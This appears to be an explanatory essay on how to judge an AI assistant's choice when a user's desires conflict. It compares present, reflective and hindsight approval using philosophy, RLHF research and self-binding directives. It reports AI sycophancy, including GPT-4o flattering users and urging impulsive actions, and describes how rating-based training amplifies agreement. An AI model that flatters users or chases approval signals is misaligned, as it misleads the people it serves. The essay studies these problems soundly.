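# Present, reflective and hindsight approval as tests of how an assistant handles a person's conflicting desires

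## Conflicting desires, and the three verdicts on an assistant's choice

An AI assistant that acts for a person, for example by ordering meals or sorting mail, often has to favour some of that person's desires over others, because people want incompatible things. One way to judge its choice is to ask whether the person approves of it. The answer depends on when they judge and in what condition. The present verdict is the person's actual judgement when the assistant acts or replies. The reflective verdict is the judgement they would give under specified ideal conditions, such as full information, calm and consistency, though they may never actually give it. The hindsight verdict is their actual judgement at a stated later time, after they have experienced the results. The three verdicts can disagree about the same choice.

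Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, give the example of Alice, who has health issues. She asks her assistant to help her be healthier and to refuse any future request she makes for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to disregard that and help her order fast food. Both instructions are clear, but no action satisfies both. Carroll and colleagues think it may be unclear whether the assistant should respect her original preference or her autonomy when she asks for fast food.

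Most of the rules developers have for conflicting instructions cover conflicts between different parties, whereas Alice is a single user who disagrees with herself. OpenAI's Model Spec sets out how its models should behave. According to OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*, each instruction has an authority level, and the model should follow the higher authority when instructions from OpenAI, developers and users conflict. For conflicts within one level, *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, a commentary on the 2025 version, gives the order as explicit over implicit, then later over earlier. Taken literally, that order means Alice gets her fast food. It is a sensible enough default, since people change their minds and mostly want the assistant to keep up. But it fits Alice badly because her first instruction was about her later ones. If the later instruction always takes precedence, she has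 no way to ask for this kind of help.

### What sort of conflict Alice has

The example does not include what happened to Alice between the two instructions, and several quite different stories fit it.

Perhaps Alice's desires never changed. On the evening in question she wants a burger, and she still wants to be healthy. In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) describe preferences as layers of short-term wants, practical goals, longer-term commitments tied to identity, and abstract values, which all operate at once and can conflict. They mention a person who works to support a family and finds that the demands of the work undermine that commitment. In Alice's case, the craving is a short-term want, avoiding fast food is a practical goal, and the health it serves may matter to her at a deeper level. Kanwal and Tran warn that a system that reduces the layers to a single objective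 will favour whichever layer is easiest to observe, which for Alice is probably the craving, since that is what she types.

Or perhaps Alice wants the burger and wishes she did not. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt centred a 1971 essay on this structure. He distinguished first-order desires, which are desires to do or not do something, from second-order desires, which are desires to have or not have a certain desire. Pomona College course notes on the essay use the example of a smoker who wants a cigarette because of nicotine addiction and wishes to be free of that want. Wanting both a burger and good health is different, because those desires conflict over what to do, whereas the wish not to want a burger is about one of them.

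Frankfurt illustrates the difference with two drug addicts who have the same physical addiction and both succumb to it. Each may want the drug and also want to refrain. One hates his addiction and wants the desire to refrain to prevail. The other, whom Frankfurt calls a "wanton", has no view about which desire should prevail and acts on whichever is stronger. Frankfurt uses the term "second-order volition" for wanting a desire to move one to act, which he distinguishes from merely wanting to have the desire. A doctor who treats addicts might want to feel their craving in order to understand it, without wanting to take the drug. Alice's first instruction looks like a second-order volition. She may or may not mind feeling the craving, but she has asked for help in keeping it from determining what she eats.

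Frankfurt's distinction does not establish that the second-order desire is what Alice really wants, or that the assistant should refuse. He allows that people can form second-order volitions capriciously, and that these can conflict with one another just as first-order desires do. The Pomona College notes ask students for an example of someone who would be freer acting on the desire she wishes she did not have. One might be a person who grew up in a household that despised idleness and now wishes she never wanted to rest. And if Alice's health issues included an eating disorder, her first instruction would seem much less wise. The notes also ask why anyone should stop at the second order, when a person can have desires about second-order desires too. Frankfurt replies that a person can end the series by committing decisively to one desire, so that no further question remains. He may be right,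 but an assistant can hardly tell from two typed messages whether Alice has made such a commitment.

A third possibility is that Alice changed her mind, either because her doctor cleared her or because she decided she would rather enjoy her food and take the risk. In that case, she has no inner conflict when she orders that evening and disagrees only with her past self.

Changes of mind over time also differ from one another. Kanwal and Tran review research on present bias, the extra weight people give to immediate rewards. People often plan to wait for the better option when both options are distant, then switch to the earlier one as it approaches, even though neither the outcomes nor their information has changed. Hunger also makes people more impatient. So Alice may change her mind at seven in the evening and change it back by breakfast without having reconsidered her views. The right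 response plausibly depends on why she changed her mind. Refusing her is obstinate if her doctor has cleared her, but it is what she asked for if this is the craving she wanted help resisting.

### Four settings that fix a verdict

The question "Would Alice approve?" is too vague to answer until we specify when she is judging, what she knows, which desires she has, and whether she is judging the outcome, the decision or the process.

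Alice's first instruction expressed her judgement when she gave it, but by the evening she asks for fast food, it is only a record of an earlier judgement. An assistant that refuses because of the instruction therefore acts against her present verdict, even though it is doing what she once told it to do.

Carroll and colleagues combine knowledge and desires in one variable, the person's "cognitive state", which covers anything that affects their evaluations, including preferences, beliefs and emotions. That suits their DR-MDP, a model of sequential choice in which an AI can change how a person evaluates outcomes. Kanwal and Tran use separate variables for preferences and beliefs, which is useful for comparing verdicts. Suppose Alice turns against fast food. She may have learned that it interferes with her medication, or she may have stopped enjoying it. Her verdict changes in both cases,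 but only in the first has she learned that she was mistaken about something.

The last setting is what Alice is judging. Suppose the assistant places the order and the food makes her ill. She can regret the outcome and still think the decision was right, given what anyone knew at the time. Now suppose the assistant gets her to choose a salad by falsely telling her that the burger place has closed. She might be glad of the salad, and even agree that she should not have had the burger, but still object to the lie. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) allows for this kind of complaint. It holds that, besides whether people get what they appear to want, it matters whether they understand the consequences of their choices, can refuse or exit, and remain able to revise their ends.

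The following settings apply to Alice on the evening of the order. The hindsight date, three months later, is arbitrary.

| Setting | Present verdict | Reflective verdict | Hindsight verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| When Alice judges | The evening she asks for fast food | Possibly never; someone else has to work out what she would say | Three months later |
| What she knows | What she happens to know that evening | Whatever the ideal conditions supply, such as the effect of one such meal on her health | How the evening went and how her health has been since |
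| Which desires she has | That evening's desires, craving included | Her desires after the specified changes, such as calm and consistency | The desires she has by then, which may be new |
| What she judges | The decision, the process, or the outcome she expects | Any of the three, if the question specifies which | Any of the three, including the actual outcome |

Only the present verdict is obvious here. Alice asked for the food, so she approves of an order and disapproves of a refusal. Her reflective verdict depends on the idealisation, meaning the specified changes to her information, reasoning or state that convert her actual verdict into a reflective one. If she is made calm but told nothing new, she may well side with her first instruction. She may side with the order if she is told that a single burger will make no difference to her condition, assuming that is true.

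The hindsight verdict has the advantage that Alice can actually give it, but she has lived through only one of the two evenings. If the assistant refused, she has to compare that evening with an imagined one in which she got the burger. Her desires may also have changed since then, and the assistant may have helped change them. Carroll and colleagues therefore distinguish "initial Alice" from "final Alice" and ask whose preferences should have authority when the two disagree.

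### Standards and signals

A verdict on an assistant's choice can be a standard, which is what makes the choice good, or a signal, which is measurable evidence of whether the choice meets the standard. Kanwal and Tran distinguish the two in their notation. They write R\* for a person's true experienced well-being over the whole course of an interaction, which they say nobody can observe directly. The system therefore estimates R\* from the person's behaviour, feedback and language. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* notes that behavioural welfare economics draws a similar distinction between what people are observed to choose and the conditions under which a choice benefits them.

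Something can be good evidence of quality and still be a bad standard for judging it. Patients' return visits are fair evidence about a doctor, because people tend to avoid doctors who treat them badly. But return visits are not what makes medicine good, and a doctor who kept every patient slightly ill would get many of them. The evidence also loses value once someone can produce it directly. A platform may learn which emotional states increase engagement, or make leaving psychologically hard, and its engagement figures will then stay high whether or not its users are better off.

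A verdict can also be the right standard but a poor signal. Suppose that what a calm, fully informed Alice would say determines whether the assistant's choice is right. Her verdict would still be a poor signal, because nobody can ask that Alice anything. So an objection to a verdict in one role may not apply to it in the other. Our inability to measure the reflective verdict counts against it as a signal, but rejecting it as a standard requires an argument that Alice's idealised opinion should not settle the matter even if we knew it.

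The distinction matters in practice because developers use human feedback to train assistants. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate or compare a model's outputs, and the developer uses their judgements to train a second model, the reward model, to predict what people will prefer. The developer then trains the assistant to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. The rater may not be the person the assistant is serving. If an annotator reads a transcript of Alice's evening and prefers the reply that refuses her, that preference is a third party's opinion and at best indirect evidence of any of Alice's own verdicts.

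### The same words in other authors' hands

Writers on this subject use terms differently, and "reflective" causes the most confusion. Kanwal and Tran use "reflective endorsement" for how much a person still supports the course things took, judging from their final preference state. This is a hindsight verdict, because the person judges as they actually turn out to be, whether or not they have become calmer or more consistent. Kanwal and Tran acknowledge that the result depends on the chosen end point, so Alice could judge the same burger differently after a week than after ten years.

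*Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) uses "reflective" in yet another sense. A language model holds a dialogue with actual users and prompts them to reflect, so that they can put their values into words. The paper draws on research suggesting that people often form preferences through such reflection rather than having them beforehand. A user's judgement at the end of the dialogue may be more considered than it would have been at the start, but it is still their actual judgement at that time, so it is a present verdict. It may come close to the reflective verdict, but showing that would require separate evidence.

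The term "retrospective" also needs care. Carroll and colleagues describe the comparisons in RLHF as retrospective because annotators judge outputs the model has already produced, so they liken standard RLHF to an objective under which the person, in their final state, evaluates everything that came before. They also list RLHF beside an objective that considers only one step at a time. Both parallels are partly right, since a rater does look back, but usually only as far as the reply. If Alice rates the assistant as soon as her order goes through, she can judge the whole conversation but has not yet eaten, so her rating is a present verdict.

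## The present verdict, given at the time of the choice

The quickest way to find out whether an assistant chose well is to ask the person at the time. The assistant acts or proposes something, and the choice counts as good if the person approves and bad if they object. Alice has asked for fast food, so by this test the assistant should order it. Her earlier instruction matters only if she still stands by it when the assistant brings it up.

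People also give this verdict without words, by clicking, staying in the conversation, rating a reply thumbs up or down, or picking one of two answers. Developers can collect far more of these responses than considered opinions.

### The case for asking now

Much of the test's appeal comes from the person's authority over her own choices. It is Alice's dinner and Alice's health. An assistant that overrules her because it thinks it knows better than she does what she wants needs a reason to think so, and it usually has none. Even when she is about to make a mistake, she may have the right to make it.

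Alice can also give her present verdict before the food arrives, which neither her idealised self nor her self three months from now can do. If the assistant has picked the wrong branch of the restaurant, correcting it takes her a few seconds. If it is about to delete the wrong mail, a verdict three months later comes too late to help. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that a thumbs-down on a ChatGPT reply usually means something went wrong. For the many requests that involve no conflict of desires, it is hard to see what a better test would be.

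### The hour and the wording

Alice's answer at seven in the evening may differ from her answer at breakfast, and an assistant that takes food orders hears from her mostly at seven. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, describe the same problem among the paid raters whose comparisons developers use in training. In their model, a rater in state s prefers reply y to reply y′ with probability

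σ(r(y | s) − r(y′ | s))

Here r is the score the rater gives a reply in that state, and σ is a function that turns a difference in scores into a probability. Training fits the reward model to the average of these probabilities over the states the raters were in. Collecting more labels reduces the effect of these states if they vary at random around a settled view, but not if the same states keep recurring and shift the scores in the same direction.

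Suppose Alice scores the burger two points above the salad when she is hungry and two points below it after breakfast. With the usual logistic form of σ, she picks the burger 88% of the time when hungry and 12% of the time after breakfast. An assistant that asked her equally often in both states would find her evenly split. If it asked nine questions in ten at dinner time, when she is hungry, she would pick the burger about 80% of the time, and another year of asking would only make that figure more precise. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk offer their account as a hypothesis with a plan for testing it, and they have not measured how far raters' states distort the data.

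Alice's answer can also depend on how the assistant words the question. She could easily say yes to "Shall I order it?" and no to "You asked me to refuse this; do you want me to drop that?", though both are honest questions. No wording is neutral, because leaving out her earlier instruction also steers her.

Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, found something similar when they had 500 people talk briefly with three unlabelled AI systems: a sycophantic one that actively affirmed the user's views, a neutral one and one that challenged the user. When asked which they would most want to keep talking to, 54.6% chose the sycophantic one. These people tended to say that it understood them best and was easiest to talk to, while those who chose the challenger were more likely to mention objective advice. In a separate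 experiment with 391 people, participants rated a sycophantic AI well above a neutral one for emotional support, but their ratings for practical advice and new perspectives did not differ significantly. So asking people which system they want to talk to would favour the sycophantic one, even though they may not find its advice more useful.

### When people do what they would rather not

Clicks are even further from a considered statement. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, start from a party guest who has nearly emptied a bowl of potato chips. The host must decide whether to refill it. The guest may love chips, or may be hoping that the host will take the bowl away. Kleinberg and colleagues build a model of online platforms around this problem. They assume that the platform wants its users to be better off, so any harm in the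 model comes from misreading them.

The user in the model consumes items one after another and has two decision-makers inside. "System 2" is the thoughtful one. It gets an average value v from each item while it remains interested, gives up W by not doing something else with the time, and stays interested after each item with probability q. Left to itself, it would consume 1/(1 − q) items on average. "System 1" is impulsive. After each item, with probability p, it moves straight on to the next without considering whether to leave. Kleinberg and colleagues call p the content's "moreishness". Once system 2 has had enough, system 1 keeps the user there for another p/(1 − p) items on average, and each of those costs W and brings no value. That gives

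expected welfare = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

expected session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

System 2 also decides whether to visit. It can foresee the overconsumption, so the user stays away if expected welfare is negative, and both quantities are then zero.

Suppose v = 2, W = 1 and q = 0.8, and the platform makes its content steadily more moreish but no better.

| Moreishness (p) | Items consumed | User's welfare |
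|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 9 | 1 |
| 5/6 | 10 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0 (the user quits) | 0 |

A platform that maximises session length chooses sessions of ten items, at which point the user gains nothing from visiting. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that, when only moreishness varies, maximising session length generally leaves the user with no gain. The platform's engagement figures rise until the user abruptly leaves.

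The platform cannot foresee this from session length. If it had instead kept p at 0 and raised q to 8/9 by making the content interesting for longer, users would again have consumed nine items on average, but their welfare would have been 9 instead of 1. Moreishness is not always bad, however. If an item's value rose by the same amount as p, so that v = 2 + p, welfare would rise from 5 to about 6.5 at p = 0.55 before falling.

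Kleinberg and colleagues suggest that platforms survey their users, for example by asking how much time they wanted to spend. At p = 0.8 in the example, the user wanted five items and consumed nine, and the difference reveals moreishness that could not be seen in the click data. The researchers do not recommend minimising this regretted use, since it would also be zero if the user never visited. Because surveys yield far less data than clicks, they propose using the answers mainly to check whether engagement is a safe guide for a given kind of content.

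The model assumes that system 2's preferences are the "actual" ones and defines welfare by them. That seems right for the chips, but less right for the person raised to despise idleness, whose thoughtful self may begrudge every hour of rest. Either way, clicks are hard to interpret, because a user who is content and a user who cannot stop can behave the same way. A click and a survey answer from the same evening are both present verdicts, so the instruction to go by what the person approves of now does not determine which to use.

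### Ratings that favour agreement

People have to stop and judge to give a rating, which they needn't do to click, but training on ratings can still contribute to sycophancy. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then a model in ChatGPT. It trained the model on several reward signals, covering such things as whether answers were correct, safe and liked by users, and the update added one based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this addition and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

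Before launch, OpenAI's standard evaluations generally looked good, and a small user trial suggested that people liked the new model. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI gave more weight to the users' response and finished the rollout on Friday 25 April. The model flattered people, and it also validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. By Sunday the company had seen enough problems to change the model's system prompt (its standing instructions), and on Monday it began restoring the previous version. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first account of the episode, said the company had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction.

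This is OpenAI's early diagnosis of its own mistake, and the update combined several changes. The company claims only that user feedback "likely" amplified the shift. It was also monitoring user feedback, among other signals, over the weekend when it recognised the problem. So present verdicts helped get the model released and may well have helped get it withdrawn.

More recent measurements suggest that ratings still favour agreement, though less uniformly than the episode might imply. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) examined three collections of human comparisons between AI replies. The researchers used a language model to score how far each reply agreed with the user, and in validation tests its judgements matched human ones about 92% of the time. They then computed a gap by taking how often the preferred reply was the more agreeable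 one and subtracting how often it was the less agreeable one.

| Dataset | Who chose between the replies | Gap overall | Gap when the user's moral or interpersonal claim was invalid |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Crowdworkers, as if they had written the requests | +10.6% | +3.4% |
| Chatbot Arena | Real users of an open platform | +8.6% | +23.4% |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | +1.5% | −2.3% |

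Ties were the most common result in all three datasets, and much of the preference for agreement appeared where the user was right. Bhattacharjee and colleagues therefore reject the simple explanation that annotators just like being agreed with. The last column is more troubling for the present verdict, because in Chatbot Arena, the dataset closest to a person judging an assistant's reply to themselves, the preference for agreement was largest when the user was wrong about a moral or interpersonal matter. The gap in that dataset also grew with the stakes, from 7.8% to 16.3%. These comparisons call for some caution because the datasets contain different mixes of claims, and the two replies in Chatbot Arena usually come from different models, which may differ in much besides agreeableness.

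Experiments can hold more of this constant. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026), 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with either a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic model. Those given the sycophantic model rated its replies higher and trusted it more, although it also left them surer that they were in the right. Cheng, Lee and colleagues' 2025 preprint of the same title put the difference in rated quality at 9%. Participants judged the two kinds of AI equally objective, according to Stanford's *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice* (2026), so they don't seem to have noticed that they were rewarding sycophancy.

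However, *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) separated several facets of sycophancy and found that people viewed an excited manner favourably but not an obsequious one. Ratings may therefore reveal sycophancy when it is obsequious but not when it is enthusiastic.

Training can enlarge even a lean of a few percentage points. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) analyse when this happens. Roughly, training pushes a model towards endorsing the user's belief if, among the replies it already tends to give, those that endorse the belief earn a higher average reward than those that do not. Such gaps were common in their computational experiments and shifted behaviour in every set-up they tried. They also derive a penalty on agreement that stops sycophancy from increasing while changing the trained model as little as possible. A developer who applies it overrules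 the raters on this point, judging that their approval is a poor signal of a good reply.

### Two present verdicts

Alice gave one present verdict when she told the assistant to refuse her and another when she ordered. A test that counts only the latest verdict gives the assistant no reason to hold her to the first.

Some psychiatric patients have arranged for others to hold them to an earlier verdict. In a self-binding directive, a person consents in advance to involuntary hospital admission and treatment during a future mental health crisis (Potthoff, Finke and colleagues, 2022, *Opportunities and risks of self-binding directives*). People write these directives while well, often after episodes in which help came too late, to instruct clinicians to overrule the refusal they expect to give when ill. Dutch law has provided for such directives since 2008, with an update in 2020 (van Melle,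 van der Ham and colleagues, 2023, *Opportunities and challenges of self-binding directives*).

*Reasons for endorsing or rejecting self-binding directives in bipolar disorder* (Gergel, Das and colleagues, 2021) analyses a British survey of people who reported a diagnosis of bipolar disorder. Of the 565 respondents who gave usable written reasons, 82% endorsed self-binding directives, 7% were ambivalent and 12% rejected them. Among those in favour, 89% said their thinking becomes distorted when they are unwell. Some thought a directive gave them more control. One respondent, who already gives staff permission to detain them if necessary, wrote, "It gives back the power to me."

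The main objection in principle is that the directive overrides what the person wants at the time. Of the 65 who rejected the idea, 26 said their thinking when unwell is still valid. "Even when I'm mad, I'm still a human", wrote one. Another enjoyed being manic, got important things done in that state, and expected a psychiatrist to press for treatment anyway. The UN Committee on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities goes further. It rejects the idea of impaired decision-making capacity and calls for an end to all involuntary treatment, although it also supports people's right to plan ahead.

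Supporters reply that the two verdicts do not have equal standing, because a severe episode can take away the capacity to decide about treatment. On this view, the directive provides a decision when the person cannot make one, rather than favouring an earlier self over a later one who is equally able to decide. Most of the survey's respondents, including many opponents, seemed to assume that clinicians would apply a directive only after the person had lost that capacity. But directives are most useful early in an episode, when it may be unclear whether the person has lost it. Gergel and colleagues are reassured that many respondents described the change as definite and unmistakable. Those descriptions are good evidence of how the change feels to people looking back, but weaker evidence that a clinician could identify it in time.

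The 82% should also be treated with caution. The response rate was 5.61%, counting carers, and the question began by telling people that some think a self-binding statement is a good idea. A more basic problem is that the respondents were presumably well enough to fill in a questionnaire, so the survey mostly recorded the verdict people give when they are well enough to write a directive. The dispute is about whether that verdict may bind them when they are unwell.

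The reply from capacity fails in Alice's case, because a craving does not remove her ability to decide about dinner. Holding her to her first instruction resembles enforcing the most controversial kind of directive that Gergel and colleagues discuss, which clinicians could apply whether or not the patient had lost capacity. But the assistant is only declining to place an order, and Alice can still ring the restaurant herself. Her earlier consent therefore has much less to justify than a patient's consent to being confined and medicated.

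The survey respondents' practical worries apply better to Alice's case. They often feared that a directive would go out of date, and Alice's would if her doctor cleared her and she forgot to tell the assistant. When she first gives the instruction, the assistant could ask how she wants to be able to cancel it. She might choose to have any cancellation take effect the next morning, which would let her change her mind while protecting her from the craving. But the assistant would still have to refuse her at seven in the evening, so anyone who holds strictly to the latest present verdict has to reject this arrangement.

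## The reflective verdict, given under ideal conditions

When Alice's instruction conflicts with her burger order, an assistant could ask what she would say if she were thinking clearly and knew the relevant facts, rather than side with either one. People do something like this when they leave an angry email until the morning, because they suspect their judgement will be better then.

Philosophers developed the idea of a reflective verdict mainly to explain what a person's good consists in, so they use it as a standard. Rosati (1995), a critic of such theories, notes that they seem to provide a standard even if nobody can use it when making a choice. That is little help to an assistant, which has to choose how to act.

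### From the actual person to the verdict and back

To reach the verdict, the assistant starts from Alice as she is, with her health issues, her tastes and any habits that earlier assistants have given her. It then imagines her with stated changes, such as knowing how one such meal would affect her condition and no longer feeling the craving. It works out what this changed Alice would say and applies her answer to the actual Alice's evening.

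The last step is easy to get wrong. The changed Alice has no craving and would happily eat a salad. If the assistant orders a salad for the actual Alice, she may pick at it and then order two burgers. The changed Alice could have predicted this and might have recommended one small burger, but only if the assistant had asked her what to do for someone with a craving. Philosophers call this kind of error the conditional fallacy. Roughly, it means explaining a thing by what would be true under certain conditions while forgetting that those conditions would change the thing itself.

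*Can Railton Avoid the Conditional Fallacy?* (2007), a blog post, describes the philosopher Peter Railton's theory as an attempt to get round this problem. In *Moral Realism*, Railton (1986) imagines giving a person, A, complete and vivid knowledge of himself and his surroundings, unlimited powers of thought and imagination, and faultless reasoning about means to ends. He calls this idealized person A+. Railton then asks what A+ would want A to want, or to seek, if A+ were in A's place. He doesn't ask what A+ wants for himself, because the two may need different things. A may badly need more information, for example, while A+ already has it all.

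His example is Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill and craves a glass of milk. Lonnie does not realise that he is dehydrated and that milk would make him worse. Lonnie-Plus, his better-informed counterpart, knows this and also knows how little Lonnie would enjoy clear liquids. Lonnie-Plus might still want Lonnie to want them, or at least to act as though he did. Tad, another traveller in the same condition, wants clear liquids, drinks them and perks up, while Lonnie stays listless.

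In Railton's account, facts about Lonnie's body and circumstances make the liquids good for him and explain why Lonnie-Plus would wish him to have them. The wishes themselves don't make the liquids good. Railton compares this to an ideally informed person's estimate of the rate of radioactive decay, which is explained by the physics but does not explain it. Lonnie-Plus is therefore closer to a perfect signal of what is good for Lonnie than to a standard for it, although the facts that count are still the ones that would move Lonnie-Plus.

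### Three idealisations of Alice

The philosopher Richard Brandt tests desires one at a time. As Loeb (1995) reports, Brandt counts a desire as rational if it would survive "cognitive psychotherapy", which means roughly as much criticism by facts and logic as possible. If Alice wants the burger because she wrongly believes it is harmless, her desire may not survive. But if she knows exactly what the meal will do to her and wants it anyway, that desire may survive, and her desire to be healthy presumably will too. If both desires pass, the assistant can't use the test to decide which one should prevail.

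Railton's version can go further, because Alice-Plus gives advice about the whole situation. She knows what one burger would do, how miserable a refusal would make Alice, and whether Alice would simply order it herself. Railton distinguishes what is good for a person in some respect from what is good for her on balance, so Alice-Plus can agree that the burger would be a pleasure and still advise against it. But if one meal would do no harm and a refusal would make Alice give up on her diet altogether, Alice-Plus may well advise her to go ahead with the evening order.

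In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2004) addressed the much larger question of what a superintelligent AI should do on humanity's behalf. He proposed starting from what humankind would wish "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and had grown up farther together. The AI would act where these extrapolated wishes agreed. Much of the proposal concerns combining the wishes of billions of people, which doesn't apply to Alice, but Yudkowsky builds it up from the case of one man, Fred, and that part does apply to her.

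Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Knowing this would be enough to correct his choice. In a harder case, Fred has decided to kill Steve. He says Steve hurts people and somebody has to stop him, but his real motive is hatred. Fred also believes that hatred is never a reason to kill, and he hopes to become someone who hates nobody. If he hated Steve less, the plan would horrify him. Yudkowsky uses "volition" to mean what a person would want after corrections like these, so he leaves the killing out of Fred's volition.

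By the same reasoning, if Alice wishes she were not controlled by her cravings, the extrapolation makes her more like that person before she gives her verdict on the burger, so her second-order desire helps determine which version of her judges. This suits Alice, but it may not suit someone who grew up despising idleness and wishes she never wanted to rest. Making her more like the person she wishes she were could produce a judge who never approves of rest. Yudkowsky's formula offers some protection, since she might drop the wish if she knew more about where it came from, but there is no guarantee that she would.

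Yudkowsky also suggests three measures of how far to trust an extrapolation, though he calls them ad hoc. "Spread" is how unpredictable the result is. "Muddle" is self-contradiction, as when a person would not want a banana if she got one but would complain if she did not. Alice could easily be muddled about the burger and regret getting it but resent not getting it. "Distance" is how hard it would be to explain the result to the actual person. When spread and muddle grow too large, Yudkowsky wants a young AI to stop guessing and leave the problem pending or call a programmer, whereas an assistant that takes food orders can ask Alice.

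Yudkowsky is also wary of people who extrapolate each other's wishes. Between friends, he says, if Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, that "settles it". He makes an exception for a wish-granting genie, because he doesn't think the genie would help Fred by warning him that a wish was dangerous and then granting it on his orders. Alice's assistant has far less power than a genie, and eating a burger is not usually dangerous. So even on Yudkowsky's view, the assistant should probably help Alice get her burger if she has heard the case against it and insists, whatever her extrapolated self would have said.

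### An adviser who has to know every life

We can easily imagine knowing all that matters about one dinner, but knowing all that matters to a person's whole good is harder, because the adviser must know what it would be like to live each life open to that person. Sobel (1994) argues in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* that the approach is unworkable, and both he and Rosati question whether any single point of view could take in so much.

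A list of facts about a life does not convey how that life feels, and some experiences interfere with others. A trained wine taster may no longer be able to taste wine as a beginner does. Someone who has vividly imagined a thousand careers may be unable to feel what a village doctor's work is like for a person who has never wanted any other. Perhaps the adviser could live the lives one after another, forgetting each before starting the next so that it didn't affect how she experienced the others. But to compare them she would have to remember them all together at the end, and the interference would return.

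Sobel also argues, in a passage that Murphy (1999) quotes, that the limitations which full information removes "play a fundamental role in shaping our capacity to value". Alice may treasure an old friend's company partly because she can only know a few people well. An adviser with unlimited powers of mind could know everybody, and might not understand why that friend's company matters so much to her.

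A defender of the test could reply that it does not have to answer every question. Some people are borderline cases of baldness, but plenty are clearly bald. Likewise, a fully informed adviser may have no verdict on whether Alice should be a chef or an engineer and still be sure that she should not eat something that will put her in hospital. Railton accepts that A+ may find several sets of wants equally appealing, in which case several options tie for best. This is a fair defence of the test for choices about what to eat. But the test may give no verdict on choices between very different lives, which is a significant limitation because those are the choices for which people are most likely to want an ideal adviser.

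### Whether she has to listen

Even if the adviser reaches a clear verdict, Alice can still ask why she should care what this person thinks. According to Norlin's (1995) review of Rosati's paper, Rosati argues that a person's good must connect with what that person cares about. A fully informed Alice has in effect been through thousands of lives that the actual Alice has not, and may now care about very different things, even though the two share a history up to a point.

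Railton's framing helps a little, since Alice-Plus has to advise on Alice's life, not her own. But he admits that such an adviser may be psychologically unable to set aside their own desires. If Alice-Plus has come to find food boring, this may affect her advice about dinner.

Beaulieu, in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, her thesis replying to Rosati, considers a more specific form of Rosati's complaint. Rosati argues that a full-information account identifies a person with her current motivations, so it cannot properly address what kind of person to be, because someone's ideals may conflict with those motivations. Beaulieu answers that a person's ideals are themselves part of her motivational system, so the idealisation can start from them as well. That answer works for Alice if resisting cravings is one of her ideals, but it does not explain why she should trust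 an adviser whose ideals have changed during the idealisation.

Yudkowsky's notion of distance suggests giving an extrapolated self less authority the harder its reasons are to explain. He also gives its objections more weight than its positive proposals. Suppose our unimaginably distant future selves would probably attach huge value to cheesecake, for reasons we cannot comprehend. He does not think we should fill our lives with cheesecake, though it may be wise to stop people destroying the cheesecakes we have. Later in the essay he doubts whether such rules should be part of the AI's starting design, because they could make it too hard to change. The reasoning behind them still seems sound for a personal assistant. A warning that Alice's future self would be horrified is a reason to pause even if she cannot follow all the details, but a claim that her future self wants her to move to Peru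 needs a better explanation.

Shemmer (2011) argues in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires* that what a person's fully informed self could reasonably want them to want depends on what information it could reliably convey to them. On this view, an adviser cannot just wish that Alice hated burgers. She must be able to reach the recommended desire rationally from where she is now. This limit keeps the advice tied to her current outlook, but it rules out some advice that might be correct.

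### Why calm, and why informed

Even if Alice accepts that some improved version of herself has authority, someone has to justify the improvements, including why the assistant should consult a calm, informed Alice and not a hungry, informed one. The obvious reason is that calm people judge better, but this seems to require a correct verdict that calm Alice is more likely to reach.

Many philosophers who appeal to ideal conditions deny that there is an independent fact for the ideal response to track. *Against Utilitarianism*, an online summary of Sobel's paper, quotes a passage saying that typical idealisers take the ideal response to constitute the normative fact, where others would take it to track one. If calm Alice's approval is what makes a dinner good for Alice, these philosophers can't justify choosing calm Alice by saying she is a good judge of dinners, so they need some other reason.

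The reason for requiring factual information can come from desires Alice already has. Fred asked for box A because he wanted the diamond, so telling him where it is serves his own aim. Railton adds that when people wonder whether something they want is really good for them, they typically feel that they know too little or are reasoning badly, and the idealisation removes these defects. This explains why the assistant should consult an Alice who knows about her medication. Requiring calm is harder to explain this way. At seven o'clock Alice wants a burger, and ordering one is an efficient way to get it, so she may be making no mistake about how to get what she wants.

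Perhaps Alice can choose the conditions herself. Yudkowsky includes this in his formula, which extrapolates people's wishes "as we wish that extrapolated". If Alice says that she trusts what she thinks at breakfast more than what she thinks at dinner time, the assistant has a reason to favor her calmer judgment, because she chose that standard herself. But at dinner time she may dismiss her breakfast view as priggish because she wasn't hungry when she formed it, so her choice of conditions may depend on when she makes it.

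Asking the ideal Alice which version of Alice is ideal is circular, because we would already need to know which version to ask. Too many versions would also pass the test by endorsing themselves. A calm Alice would probably recommend being calm, and an Alice whom years of advertising had turned into a fast-food enthusiast might say that the advertising had improved her judgment.

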